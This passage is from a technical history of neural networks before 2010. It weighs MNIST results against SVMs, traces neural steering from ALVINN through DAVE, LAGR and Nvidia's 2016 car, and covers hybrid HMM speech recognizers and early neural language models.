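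Later results strengthened this argument. Keysers compared four leading systems: the SVM of DeCoste and Schölkopf, the network of Simard and colleagues, and two nearest-neighbor systems that bend one image to fit another before measuring how much they differ. All four had some way to handle variation in handwriting, and Keysers concluded that the choice of classifier mattered somewhat less than this. The Hitachi SVM in the table matched the best neural network of its year. By 2007 a convolutional network with random features instead of learned ones had reached 0.89% error without deformed images, slightly better than LeNet-5 under the same condition. This suggests that recognizing digits did not require much feature learning either.

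But the argument depends on a tie between SVMs and neural networks, and their scores were less close than they look. The SVM that certainly made no use of pixel layout had an error rate of 1.4%, while LeNet-5, also without deformed images, had 0.95%. That is 140 mistakes against 95, a gap of about three standard errors if the two tests are treated as independent, which is too large to attribute to chance. The SVMs that reached 0.8% and 0.56% did use pixel layout, because they relied on shifted images, and shifting an image requires knowing where its pixels are. Their designers had put in by hand some of the knowledge that a convolutional network has in its architecture.

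Knowledge about images helped on digits, and researchers had several good ways to supply it. The benchmark didn't show whether people could supply it by hand for harder images, where it is much less obvious which changes leave an object the same. The skeptics were right that results on digits couldn't settle this, but that doesn't mean the answer was unfavorable to neural networks.

MNIST's digits were already separated, scaled and centered, which also removed some of the variation that convolutional networks handled best. LeCun and colleagues warned that real systems face badly cut characters, stray marks and shifting positions, and that an experiment of this kind would not show how important it was to handle them. They estimated that LeNet-5 could read digits from about half to twice the usual size, shifted vertically by half their height, or rotated by 30 degrees. They gave examples but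 no comparison with SVMs under these conditions, so readers could not fully verify the advantage.

### Was the gap of 2003 real?

After 2003, people most often compared the 0.56% error rate of DeCoste and Schölkopf's SVM with the 0.4% of Simard and colleagues' network, which are 56 and 40 mistakes on 10,000 test images. If each system were tested on its own random sample of digits, its number of mistakes would vary from sample to sample by about the square root of that number. The standard error of the difference would then be about √(56 + 40), or 9.8 mistakes. The gap of 16 mistakes is 1.6 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of about two for statistical significance.

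The network's score before rounding was actually 0.42%, which narrows the gap to 14 images and 1.4 standard errors.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because both systems read the same 10,000 digits. Images that both got right or both got wrong carry no information about which system is better. Only the disagreements count. If n₁ is the number of images that only the SVM misread and n₂ the number that only the network misread, the right statistic is

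z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

Testing whether the network and the SVM differ significantly requires a list of each one's mistakes, which published error rates do not provide. Keysers obtained the network's results from Simard, took the SVM's mistakes from the paper by DeCoste and Schölkopf, and printed both lists. The lists share 20 images, while 36 appear only on the SVM's and 22 only on the network's, which gives z = 14/√58, or about 1.8.

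Keysers used a bootstrap instead. He drew many new test sets at random from the 10,000 images and counted how often each system did better, which gave a 96% probability that the network was really better. That is reasonable evidence of a small advantage over one particular SVM, but not over SVMs in general, since the Hitachi system had the same error rate as the network and Keysers did not have its list of mistakes.

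There was also little room left for improvement. AT&T estimated from part of the test set that humans misread about 0.2% of the digits, or about 20 images in the full set. Keysers judged that some test digits, such as certain 4s and 9s, were impossible to tell apart from the image alone. Only eight images were misclassified by all four of his systems, and a simple vote among the four would have cut the error rate to 0.35%. He concluded that further gains might be largely due to chance and to tuning on the test set, and that the field needed benchmarks as influential as MNIST for harder problems.

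### The lost digits

Tuning on the test set was a serious worry because hundreds of groups used the same 10,000 images. Even honest researchers who try many variants and publish the best one will report a score that is partly luck. To measure this effect, Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt the 50,000 test digits that LeCun's group had never released.

They had a two-paragraph description from 1994 and some old Bell Labs code. Following the description gave them a training set with one 0 too many and one 8 too few. The extra 0 was a duplicate that the creators of MNIST had noticed and removed. They then matched their images to the official ones pixel by pixel, corrected their procedure, and repeated this over several versions. Once their images agreed closely with the official ones, they trained several kinds of system without deformed images and tested them on both the official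 digits and the rebuilt ones.

| System | Official 10,000 digits | Rebuilt 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| SVM | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Variant of LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 2016 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11, a convolutional network of 2014 | 0.37% | 0.53% |

Every system did somewhat worse on the rebuilt digits, but their ranking hardly changed. Only the two modern networks swapped places, and their scores were too close for the swap to mean anything. Yadav and Bottou attributed the stable order to testing every system on the same images. In their example, one system made 200 mistakes and another made 170, with 40 images misread only by the first and 10 only by the second. The second would still count as better at 95% confidence after more than 4,500 comparisons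 of this kind, while the error rates alone would be too uncertain to separate the two after only 50.

Reuse may not be the only reason for the higher error rates. Only 48 Census employees, all neat writers, wrote half of the official test digits, so that test may have been a little easier from the start.

LeNet-5 beat the plain SVM by 0.65 percentage points on the official test and by 0.72 on the rebuilt one. With 50,000 images in the rebuilt test, the 0.72-point gap is more than nine standard errors, so LeNet-5's lead in 1998 was not an accident of the test set. Yadav and Bottou did not test virtual SVMs or elastic deformation, so their results don't change what Keysers found about the much closer contest of 2002 and 2003.

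Students wrote the digits in the first 5,001 official test images, and Census employees wrote the rest, which helps to interpret Keysers's lists of mistakes. The SVM made 45 of its 56 mistakes on students' digits and 11 on employees' digits, while the network made 24 and 18. The network's whole lead came from the students' messier handwriting. It did slightly worse on the employees' neater digits, although a difference of seven images could easily be chance.

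### Cost and data

*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, an earlier Bell Labs comparison by eleven researchers including LeCun, Jackel and Vapnik, measured training time, recognition time and memory as well as accuracy. The methods differed far more clearly in time and memory than in error rate. The table gives the number of multiply-and-add operations each method needed to read one digit, mostly as reported by Burges and Schölkopf.

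| System | Error rate | Operations per digit |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.8% | about 350,000 |
| Boosted LeNet-4 | 0.7% | about 450,000 |
| SVM | 1.4% | about 14 million |
| Virtual SVM | 1.0% | about 28 million |
| Reduced-set SVM | 1.1% | about 650,000 |

The ordinary SVM needed about 40 times as much arithmetic as LeNet-5 because it had to compare every new digit with its support vectors. Its ten classifiers had 19,523 support vectors, counting repeats, and each was a complete image. LeNet-5 had to store only its 60,000 parameters. It took two to three days to train, but that did not slow the finished check reader a bank would buy.

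SVM researchers soon reduced the computation needed for recognition. The reduced-set method replaces the support vectors with far fewer artificial ones, chosen so that the boundary hardly moves. Burges and Schölkopf cut the virtual SVM from 44,444 vectors to 890, and the error rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.1%. *Handwritten Digit Classification* (2009) describes an SVM that reached 0.79% using histograms of edge directions, a hand-designed feature. It was about as fast as the quickest neural networks and much easier to train. Needing less computation was therefore a real advantage for neural networks in 1998, but on digits that advantage was shrinking.

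The amount of training data mattered more in the long run. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and its error rate was still falling at 60,000. Adding 540,000 deformed copies of the digits lowered the error rate from 0.95% to 0.8%. The researchers predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as training databases grew.

A falling error rate was not enough to support that prediction, because other methods also improve with more data. Keysers cites a 1994 study of nearest-neighbor classifiers for the rule that ten times as much training data roughly halves the error rate in character recognition. The more important difference was how the computation needed to classify a digit grows with the training data. A network of fixed size takes no longer to classify a digit after training on a million examples than after a thousand, but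 a kernel machine usually slows down because it needs more support vectors as the data grow. The virtual SVM, which also trained on shifted copies, had more than twice as many support vectors as the original. A network can also train on a stream of new examples and discard each one after use, as Simard's did with its warped digits. Keysers considered this the neural network's one slight advantage over its rivals.

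MNIST was a poor test of the prediction because it stayed at 60,000 training images, and researchers could get more only by deforming those. Simard and his co-authors concluded from their results that the benchmark was too small for most methods to learn the task properly.

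## How well did neural networks steer vehicles?

When a neural network steers a vehicle, each answer changes what the camera sees next, so small errors can add up until the vehicle is in a position that no training example covered. This doesn't happen on MNIST, where misreading one digit has no effect on the next. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had to deal with accumulating errors in the late 1980s when he built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network). It steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that the university had equipped with cameras, computers and a laser range finder.

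### How ALVINN worked

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described the first version of a neural network that steered a van using a small camera image and a coarse range-finder image. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. It drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through woods on the Carnegie Mellon campus, in sunny fall weather. The university's conventional image-processing program drove the same path about as accurately at one meter per second, but it ran on a faster computer.

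Pomerleau's main argument for the network was that it saved labor. Backpropagation had produced a fairly good road follower in half an hour, while the university's vision groups had needed many months of programming and tuning. That half hour did not include the work of writing the road simulator, which had nearly 200 parameters. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on gently curving simulated roads failed at a real sharp bend, and that simulating highways or open country would have been prohibitively complex.

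He therefore switched to real images and simplified the network. It worked in four steps:

1. The program shrinks the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. Each of four or five hidden units adds up all 960 pixels, using its own weights.
3. Each of 30 output units combines the hidden units. The unit at the far left stands for a sharp left turn, the middle of the row for driving straight and the unit at the far right for a sharp right turn.
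4. The program finds the most active output unit and steers toward the center of the "hill" of activity around it.

With four hidden units, the network had only about 4,000 weights, a fifteenth of LeNet-5's total. Training asked for a smooth hill of activity around the right direction, not for a single active unit. The target for each unit was

xᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/10)

where dᵢ is the unit's distance from the correct direction, counted in units. If the correct direction falls halfway between two units, both have a target of 0.98, their outer neighbors 0.80, and the next ones out 0.54. Two nearly identical views of a road then call for nearly identical outputs, which is easier to learn than turning one unit off and the next one on.

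### Learning from a human driver

While a person drove, the program trained the network to match the person's steering for the current camera image. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, the training data had no examples of how to get back there. Long straight stretches also filled the data with nearly identical images, and the network lost what it had learned about curves. Asking the driver to swerve on purpose would have been dangerous in traffic and would have taught the network to swerve.

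Pomerleau's solution was to alter the images. In the version that Pomerleau, in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, described, the program made 14 extra copies of each image, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 0.6 meters to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. Each copy needed its own steering answer, and the program chose the arc that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. The radius of that arc is

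r = (l² + d²) / 2d

where l is the distance to the target point and d is how far to the side of it the van would end up by driving straight on. Suppose the driver is going straight, the target is 20 meters ahead and the copy shows the van half a meter off center. Then r = (400 + 0.25) / 1, or about 400 meters, which is a gentle correction.

The program kept 200 training images in memory and chose which ones to replace so that left and right turns stayed balanced. After about four minutes of driving, the network could take over the steering.

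Pomerleau tested how much each part helped by training three networks on one stretch of a bicycle path and letting them drive another at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on the raw camera images soon ran off the right side because its training had ended in a long right turn. The network that also trained on the shifted images followed the path but averaged 29 centimeters right of center. The network trained with both the shifted images and the balanced memory averaged less than 3 centimeters right of center.

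In a separate test he compared the network with its human trainer. A tube dripped water behind the van, and he measured the trail before it dried. Over three runs at 5 miles per hour, the network averaged 1.6 centimeters right of center and the person 4.0, although the person's line was steadier. The network steered well in this test, which covered about a hundred meters of quiet path.

### The record run and the failures

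ALVINN's best results came on a highway. In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) trained the network on two miles of a four-lane road near Pittsburgh and let it drive in the left lane, away from the exit ramps. Its longest run without human intervention was 21.2 miles, at an average of 45 miles per hour in ordinary traffic, and its other two long runs were slightly over 10 miles each. Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany had set the previous record of about 12 miles with hand-programmed lane tracking on a new, closed stretch of autobahn. ALVINN reached 55 miles per hour, the limit set by the vehicle and Pennsylvania law. It only steered, and a safety driver sat ready to take over.

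The failures had a common cause. The network used anything in the image that went along with the correct steering, whether or not it had anything to do with the road:

- An early highway network ran for four miles and then swerved at a bridge, where barriers replaced the grass beside the road.
- A network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left.
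- Networks trained without snow could not drive in snow, which made the road darker than its surroundings instead of lighter.
- In some early shifted images, the program had smeared the edges, and the network learned to steer by the length of the smear. Fixing this cut its steering error by 37%.

Longer training would not necessarily have helped with bridges. Pomerleau pointed out that grass is usually a good guide, so a network that minimizes its total error will keep using it despite a large error on the rare bridge. Instead, he added random patches to the edges of most training images, which taught the network to ignore the edges. The network that drove 21.2 miles was trained this way. It crossed the bridge safely, and its run ended where the road changed width.

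He dealt with the remaining variety by training a separate network for each kind of road. This made each network quick to train, but another program had to decide which one should steer.

### Why RALPH drove across the country

In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, also of Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself most of the way. The steering program was RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler, which, unlike ALVINN, was not a neural network. Carnegie Mellon's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* says that RALPH sampled the image, then found the road's curvature and the vehicle's distance from the center of the lane.

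RALPH found the road's curvature by resampling the image of the road ahead as if from above, trying several different amounts of straightening, and keeping the one that best lined up the lane markings, ruts and edges. It then compared the pattern of light and dark across the road with a stored pattern to measure how far the vehicle had drifted. It adapted to a new road by storing a new pattern, which took far less time than training a network.

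According to Jalopnik, the idea for RALPH came to Pomerleau while he was driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains, and he dropped ALVINN at once. He built RALPH between January and the spring of 1995, and it soon matched ALVINN on local roads. He kept the insight secret, but ALVINN's failures suggest why he switched. A cross-country trip covers many kinds of road, but the lane on each has some pattern running along it, so a program built around that fact needed no retraining.

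The drive covered 2,850 miles, according to *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996). The two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, as Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!* notes, so the drive tested only steering, as ALVINN's runs had. The trip was strong evidence for anyone who doubted neural networks, because Pomerleau, who knew the most about steering with them, had replaced his own network with a few hand-designed rules and then driven more than a hundred times as far as ALVINN's record run.

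### DAVE

Eight years later, LeCun, by then at New York University, tried again with a convolutional network. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the project, and a small company, Net-Scale Technologies, did much of the work. Net-Scale's *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) reports that the hardware cost about $30,000 and the project took seven months. The vehicle, called DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), was a radio-controlled toy truck 50 centimeters long. Its two cameras sent pictures to a nearby computer, which steered the truck.

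DAVE had to avoid obstacles on open ground, which is harder than following a road because obstacles can look like anything. For *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues collected examples in parks, backyards and construction sites on 17 days in the winter of 2003 to 2004. A person wearing video goggles drove the truck straight ahead and turned only to avoid obstacles. The network took in a pair of color images, each 149 by 58 pixels, and produced two numbers, one for steering left and one for steering right. Some of its first filters combined the two cameras' images, so the network could learn to judge distance from the differences between them. It had about 72,000 adjustable weights and trained on 95,000 image pairs, less than two hours of video.

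The team deliberately gave the network images from only one moment at a time. Several successive frames would have shown how sharply the truck was already turning, and because people steer smoothly, the current turn predicts the next one very well. A network trained on successive frames would have learned to copy the current turn, and the truck would have driven in circles.

On 32,000 test pairs, DAVE's choice among left, straight and right differed from the driver's 35.8% of the time. That figure overstates how badly it drove, because going around a tree on either side may be fine and starting a turn slightly early counts as an error. LeCun and his co-authors therefore relied on a plot of steering angles, which suggested that the truck would have avoided all but a few obstacles, and on videos of it weaving through cluttered yards at about 2 meters per second.

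Twelve years later, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reported that DAVE averaged only about 20 meters between crashes in complex surroundings. At 2 meters per second, that is one crash every ten seconds. The team, which included veterans of the project, concluded that DAVE was not reliable enough to replace systems built from separate modules for seeing, planning and steering.

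### LAGR

The crashes did not deter DARPA. According to New York University's page on the project, DAVE's success contributed to the decision to launch LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Robots), which ran from December 2004 to 2008. DAVE had not quite changed the mind of a skeptical sponsor, though, because LAGR's manager at DARPA, Larry Jackel, had run the Bell Labs group behind the check reader and had bet on neural networks in 1995.

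LAGR gave every team the same robot and the same baseline software to improve on. The robot had to cross unfamiliar country to a point given by GPS, using only cameras to see the terrain. The baseline judged distance by stereo, comparing the views of two cameras. This worked only out to about 12 meters, so a robot could enter a dead end that a person would have noticed from much farther away.

LeCun's group used the short-range stereo to train long-range vision while the robot was moving:

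1. The stereo program labels nearby patches of terrain as ground or obstacle.
2. The software cuts out the matching pieces of the camera image and rescales them, so that a bush looks about the same size near and far.
3. A convolutional network, trained beforehand, reduces each piece to a short list of features.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict the stereo labels from these features and keeps learning as new labels come in.
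5. The classifier then judges terrain far beyond the reach of stereo.

In an earlier form of the method, when stereo identified an object at close range, the program also gave that label to earlier views of the object from farther away. Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues (2007) reported in *Online Learning for Offroad Robots* that the robot could then recognize obstacles and paths at 30 to 40 meters, about three times the range of stereo. In *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving*, Hadsell, Ben and colleagues (2009) claimed accurate classification "up to the horizon".

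The gain over the baseline is therefore clearest in viewing distance. Seeing farther does not directly make trips faster or safer, because speed and safety also depend on the planning software. DAVE's network turned pixels into steering commands, whereas LAGR's network judged terrain, and ordinary programs supplied its labels and planned the route.

### The desert race

DARPA was also running the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. In 2004 the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanley, a Volkswagen from Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford, won the $2 million prize in just under seven hours.

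Lasers on Stanley's roof scanned the ground ahead, and its software built a map from the scans, marking a spot as an obstacle when nearby points differed too much in height. Stanley learned from data, but no neural network steered it. The team tuned the obstacle detector with examples of ground that a person had driven over. The software also used a camera to find distant terrain similar in color to the ground that the lasers had found safe, so that the car could drive faster. Here too, short-range sensors trained long-range vision, but with a simple statistical model of color instead of learned features.

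The race was a different test from LAGR, because Stanley had lasers and a list of route coordinates, while LAGR's robots had only cameras and drove on unknown ground. But the race was the result other engineers saw, and the vehicles in second and third place, both from Carnegie Mellon, also relied on lasers, maps and separate modules. In 2005 it was reasonable to conclude that anyone who needed a vehicle to reach its destination should build it that way.

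### Nvidia's return to the idea

In 2015 the chip maker Nvidia started a new project modeled on DAVE. Jackel and two of DAVE's builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, were on the team. The network took in camera pixels and output 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn, because r is infinite on a straight road. Cameras on the left and right of the car supplied off-center views, and software shifted and rotated these further. The team paired each altered image with the steering that would return the car to its lane within two seconds, which is essentially ALVINN's method.

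| | ALVINN, 1992 | DAVE, 2004 | Nvidia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | about 4,000 | about 72,000 | about 250,000 |
| Training data | a few minutes of driving | under two hours of video | selected from 72 hours of driving |
| Result | 21.2 miles on one highway | about 20 meters between crashes in complex terrain | about 98% of the time on a typical local drive |

Nvidia's car steered itself 98% of the time between the company's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, and a nearby town, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of human control. By that measure, 98% would mean about one intervention every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without an intervention.

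ALVINN's best highway run had been twice as long as Nvidia's. Nvidia's advance was to train a single network on varied conditions, including highways, local roads, unpaved roads, rain, snow and darkness, whereas Pomerleau had needed a new network for each kind of road. Nvidia's team attributed the difference from ALVINN to convolutional networks and to 25 years of growth in data and computing power. They called their results preliminary and wrote that they needed better ways to verify that the network was robust.

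## What did neural networks achieve in speech and language before 2010?

In speech recognition, as in check reading, neural networks worked as one part of a larger system. The rest was usually a hidden Markov model, or HMM, the standard tool for speech since the 1980s. An HMM recognizer turns a recording into words in five steps:

1. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, often 100 per second, and reduces each one to a list of numbers describing its sound.
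2. It represents every word as a chain of phones, the individual speech sounds, and every phone as one or more states. From one frame to the next, the speaker either stays in a state or moves on, so a vowel can last a long or a short time.
3. An acoustic model estimates how probable each frame would be if the speaker were in each state.
4. A language model estimates how probable each sequence of words is, whatever the recording sounds like.
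5. The Viterbi algorithm, which the check reader also used, finds the words with the highest combined probability.

The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show them. Standard recognizers handled the third step with mixtures of bell-shaped curves, fitted separately to the training frames for each state. Around 1990 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan began using a multilayer perceptron for this step instead. They left the timing to the HMM because nobody then knew a principled way to turn a stream of sound into a sequence of words with a network alone.

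### How the hybrids worked

The HMM needs p(x | q), the probability of frame x given state q, but a network trained to classify frames estimates the reverse, P(q | x). Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, give a proof of this. Suppose that 60% of the frames with a certain sound are an *s* and 40% are a *z*. Training pushes the *s* output, g, toward 1 on the first group and toward 0 on the second, and the average squared error

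0.6(1 − g)² + 0.4g²

is smallest when g = 0.6. Bayes' rule then converts the output into what the HMM needs:

P(q | x) / P(q) = p(x | q) / p(x)

The recognizer divides each output by the state's share of the training frames. It can ignore p(x), which is the same for every state. If *s* makes up 10% of all frames and *z* makes up 4%, outputs of 0.6 for *s* and 0.4 for *z* become 6 and 10. The frame is therefore better evidence for *z*, although the network gave *s* the higher probability. Without the division, the recognizer would count the frequency of *s* twice, because the language model and the dictionary already account for it.

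The proof assumes that the network is large enough and that training reaches the lowest possible error, which backpropagation cannot guarantee. Bourlard and Morgan replied that networks trained on a lot of speech gave outputs close to the true probabilities anyway.

### Results against the standard systems

Bourlard and Morgan reported that in several controlled tests their simple hybrids were at least as accurate as comparable HMM recognizers and used less memory and computing time. Those HMM recognizers had only one model per phone. The best standard recognizers used context-dependent models, with separate versions of a phone for different neighbors, since the *t* in "tea" differs from the *t* in "tree". Context-dependent models greatly improved systems based on bell-shaped curves, and hybrid builders had to find ways to use them too. In the early 1990s researchers at SRI International,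 a Californian research institute, did so in *Multiple state context dependent phonetic modeling with MLP*. Their network made 20% fewer word errors on average than their earlier hybrid on a standard test of spoken naval queries.

Tony Robinson's group at Cambridge University built the best-known hybrid, ABBOT, around a recurrent network, so the estimate for each frame could draw on everything earlier in the sentence. *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* later credited this design with good accuracy from far fewer parameters than comparable HMM systems.

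ABBOT, a hybrid system from Cambridge's engineering department, took part in the US government's speech tests of late 1993 (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994, *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system*). NIST scored the tests and ranked LIMSI, a French laboratory, first on the main large-vocabulary test (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994, *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*). A conventional HMM system from the same department as ABBOT scored so close to LIMSI's that the difference was not significant. None of the systems in NIST's highlights was a hybrid.

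The test was too small to rank the systems finely. It had only ten speakers, three of whom talked fast and caused unusually many errors. Pallett and colleagues noted that many differences between systems were small and that larger test sets would have been more informative. A hybrid that scored somewhat behind the leaders could have been nearly as good as they were, but its score gave researchers no reason to switch.

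ABBOT kept improving. In *Connectionist Acoustic Modelling in the ABBOT System* (1998), Cook, Robinson and Christie tested it on British speakers reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Combining four networks, some of which processed the sound backward in time, brought the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) to 16.4%. Adding context-dependent models lowered it to 13.8%.

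The test sentences came from SQALE, a European project that compared four recognizers in four languages. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists error rates of 13% to 20% for those recognizers under strict conditions. ABBOT's 13.8% is near the low end, but Cook's group obtained it after the official comparison had ended, and the range covers several languages.

### Why the hybrids stayed a minority

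One reason was the amount of computation that training required. Cook and colleagues called training large recurrent networks "computationally very expensive". They attached small extra networks to their main network's internal state to avoid retraining it for context-dependent models. A laboratory fitting bell-shaped curves could divide the recordings among many machines and add up the results. Backpropagation was much harder to divide among machines because it adjusts the weights after every few examples.

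The standard method also had better shared tools. Laboratories around the world adopted the Cambridge HMM toolkit behind the conventional system of 1993, so a newcomer could start from a working recognizer. Hybrids were at best about as accurate, and they required slower experiments and skills that few speech engineers had. In 1996, Bourlard and Morgan argued with Hynek Hermansky that judging every new idea by its immediate benchmark score would stop people from pursuing promising ones. The speech breakthroughs of 2009 to 2011 used the hybrid design again, with deeper networks in the same role.

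### The n-gram and its weakness

Even ABBOT, which was built around neural networks, used an n-gram language model based on word counts from 37.2 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. For example, a trigram model (n = 3) estimates the probability of "room" after "in a" by counting how often "in a room" occurs in the training text and dividing by the count of "in a".

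Most possible word sequences never occur in the training text. With a vocabulary of about 18,000 words, there are 5.8 trillion possible three-word sequences, and 14 million words of text can contain at most one in 400,000 of them. Estimating probabilities from raw counts would give the rest a probability of zero, so a recognizer could never output them. Smoothing methods therefore move some probability to unseen sequences, mostly by falling back on shorter ones. If "in a pantry" never occurred, the model relies on how often "pantry" follows "a". The most successful method was Kneser-Ney smoothing, which dates from the mid-1990s.

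Falling back on shorter sequences discards context and ignores similarities between words. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave the example of a training text that contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". This sentence should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, because each word has a counterpart with a similar role. A table of counts, however, treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated entries.

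### The neural language model of Bengio and colleagues

An earlier version, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000), appeared at NIPS, so at least one paper with "neural" in its title got through in the year when organizers remarked on how badly "neural networks" did there. The model predicts the next word in four steps:

1. It looks up each of the last n − 1 words in a table, C, which holds a list of m numbers for every word in the vocabulary. These lists are the word vectors. The table is the same for every position in the sentence.
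2. It joins the vectors end to end into one long list, x.
3. A hidden layer computes tanh(d + Hx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps each unit's value between −1 and 1.
4. An output layer computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx). The term Wx is an optional shortcut around the hidden layer.

Backpropagation adjusts the weights b, d, H, U and W together with the word vectors in C. If "cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, these adjustments push their vectors in similar directions. The rest of the network is smooth, so similar vectors give similar predictions, and training on a sentence about a cat raises the probability of many sentences about dogs. Bengio's group also tried fixed vectors computed in advance from how often words occurred near each other, without success.

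To turn scores into probabilities, the model uses the softmax formula:

P(w) = e^(y_w) / Σᵢ e^(yᵢ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only four words and the model had just read "a dog was running in a":

| Next word | Score y | e^y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| room | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| bedroom | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
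| street | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| of | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 11.48 | 1.00 |

The probability of "room" depends on all four scores, so the model has to compute them all even to find that one probability. In training it must also correct all four. If the next word was actually "bedroom", that score should rise in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, and the others should fall in proportion to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.03.

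Scoring every word in a realistic vocabulary takes a great deal of computation. The larger network of Bengio and colleagues had a vocabulary of 17,964 words, represented each word with 100 numbers, and used five words of context and 60 hidden units. Each score took about 560 multiplications, so scoring the whole vocabulary took about 10 million, or 99.7% of the network's computation. An n-gram model needs a few lookups for the same prediction. The network had about 11.9 million parameters, nearly 200 times as many as LeNet-5.

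### Perplexity, and how much the network gained

Researchers compare language models by their perplexity on unseen text. Perplexity is the geometric average of 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, so lower is better. If a model gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time.

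Bengio and colleagues used two collections of text: the Brown corpus, a varied sample of English writing, and news stories from the Associated Press.

| | Brown corpus | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Words of training text | 800,000 | about 14 million |
| Smoothed trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
| Neural network alone | 276 | not reported |
| Neural network averaged with a trigram | 252 | 109 |

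Bengio and colleagues reported that the best n-gram's perplexity was 24% higher than the averaged model's on the Brown corpus and 8% higher on the news. Equivalently, the averaged model's perplexity was 19% lower on Brown and 7% lower on the news. Averaging the network with a trigram always helped, because the two models gave low probabilities to different words. The network also did better on its own, at least on the smaller Brown corpus, where its perplexity was 12% lower than the best n-gram's.

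That best n-gram model also grouped words by similarity. It put each word in one of 500 classes and counted sequences of classes, so it could use some of the likeness between "cat" and "dog", but the network's learned vectors worked better. The network also benefited more from a longer context. On the Brown corpus, increasing the context from two words to four lowered the network's perplexity from 293 to 279, while the Kneser-Ney model's fell only from 323 to 321.

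On the larger news collection, however, the n-gram did benefit from more context, and its perplexity fell from 127 with two words of context to 117 with four. A skeptic could conclude that the network's lead came from a shortage of text and would keep shrinking as the text grew. The experiment couldn't rule this out, but the network was also undertrained. Three weeks on 40 processors allowed only five passes through the news, and the network showed no sign of overfitting when training stopped.

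### Making the network affordable

Most of the work over the next seven years went into avoiding the sum over the whole vocabulary. In 2003, Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Senécal reported that they had sped up training a hundredfold with a variant of the model that corrected only a small sample of words at each step.

Holger Schwenk, working with Jean-Luc Gauvain at LIMSI, the laboratory that had done best in the 1993 speech tests, put a neural language model into a full speech recognizer. His network predicted only the couple of thousand most frequent words and left the rest to an n-gram. The recognizer used the n-gram to produce a graph of plausible sentences, and the network rescored only those. *Continuous Space Language Models* (2007) describes how Schwenk trained the network on several hundred million words by using a different random part of the text on each pass. Averaged with a well-smoothed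 four-gram, the network lowered the word error rate by between 0.4 and almost 1 percentage point on every language and task he tried. The result was respectable, since recognizers of that period often improved by small steps, but it was easy to overlook.

In *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model* (2005), Frederic Morin and Bengio instead put the words at the ends of a branching tree and had the network estimate the probability of going left or right at each fork. If the three turns on the way to a word have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A balanced tree with 16,384 words has only 14 forks on the way to each word, so the network computes 14 probabilities instead of 16,384 scores. In practice, this made it about 200 times faster. The tree came from WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings, and the predictions were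 less accurate than the full network's but still better than a trigram model's. In 2008 Andriy Mnih and Hinton built the tree automatically from learned word vectors and removed the loss in accuracy.

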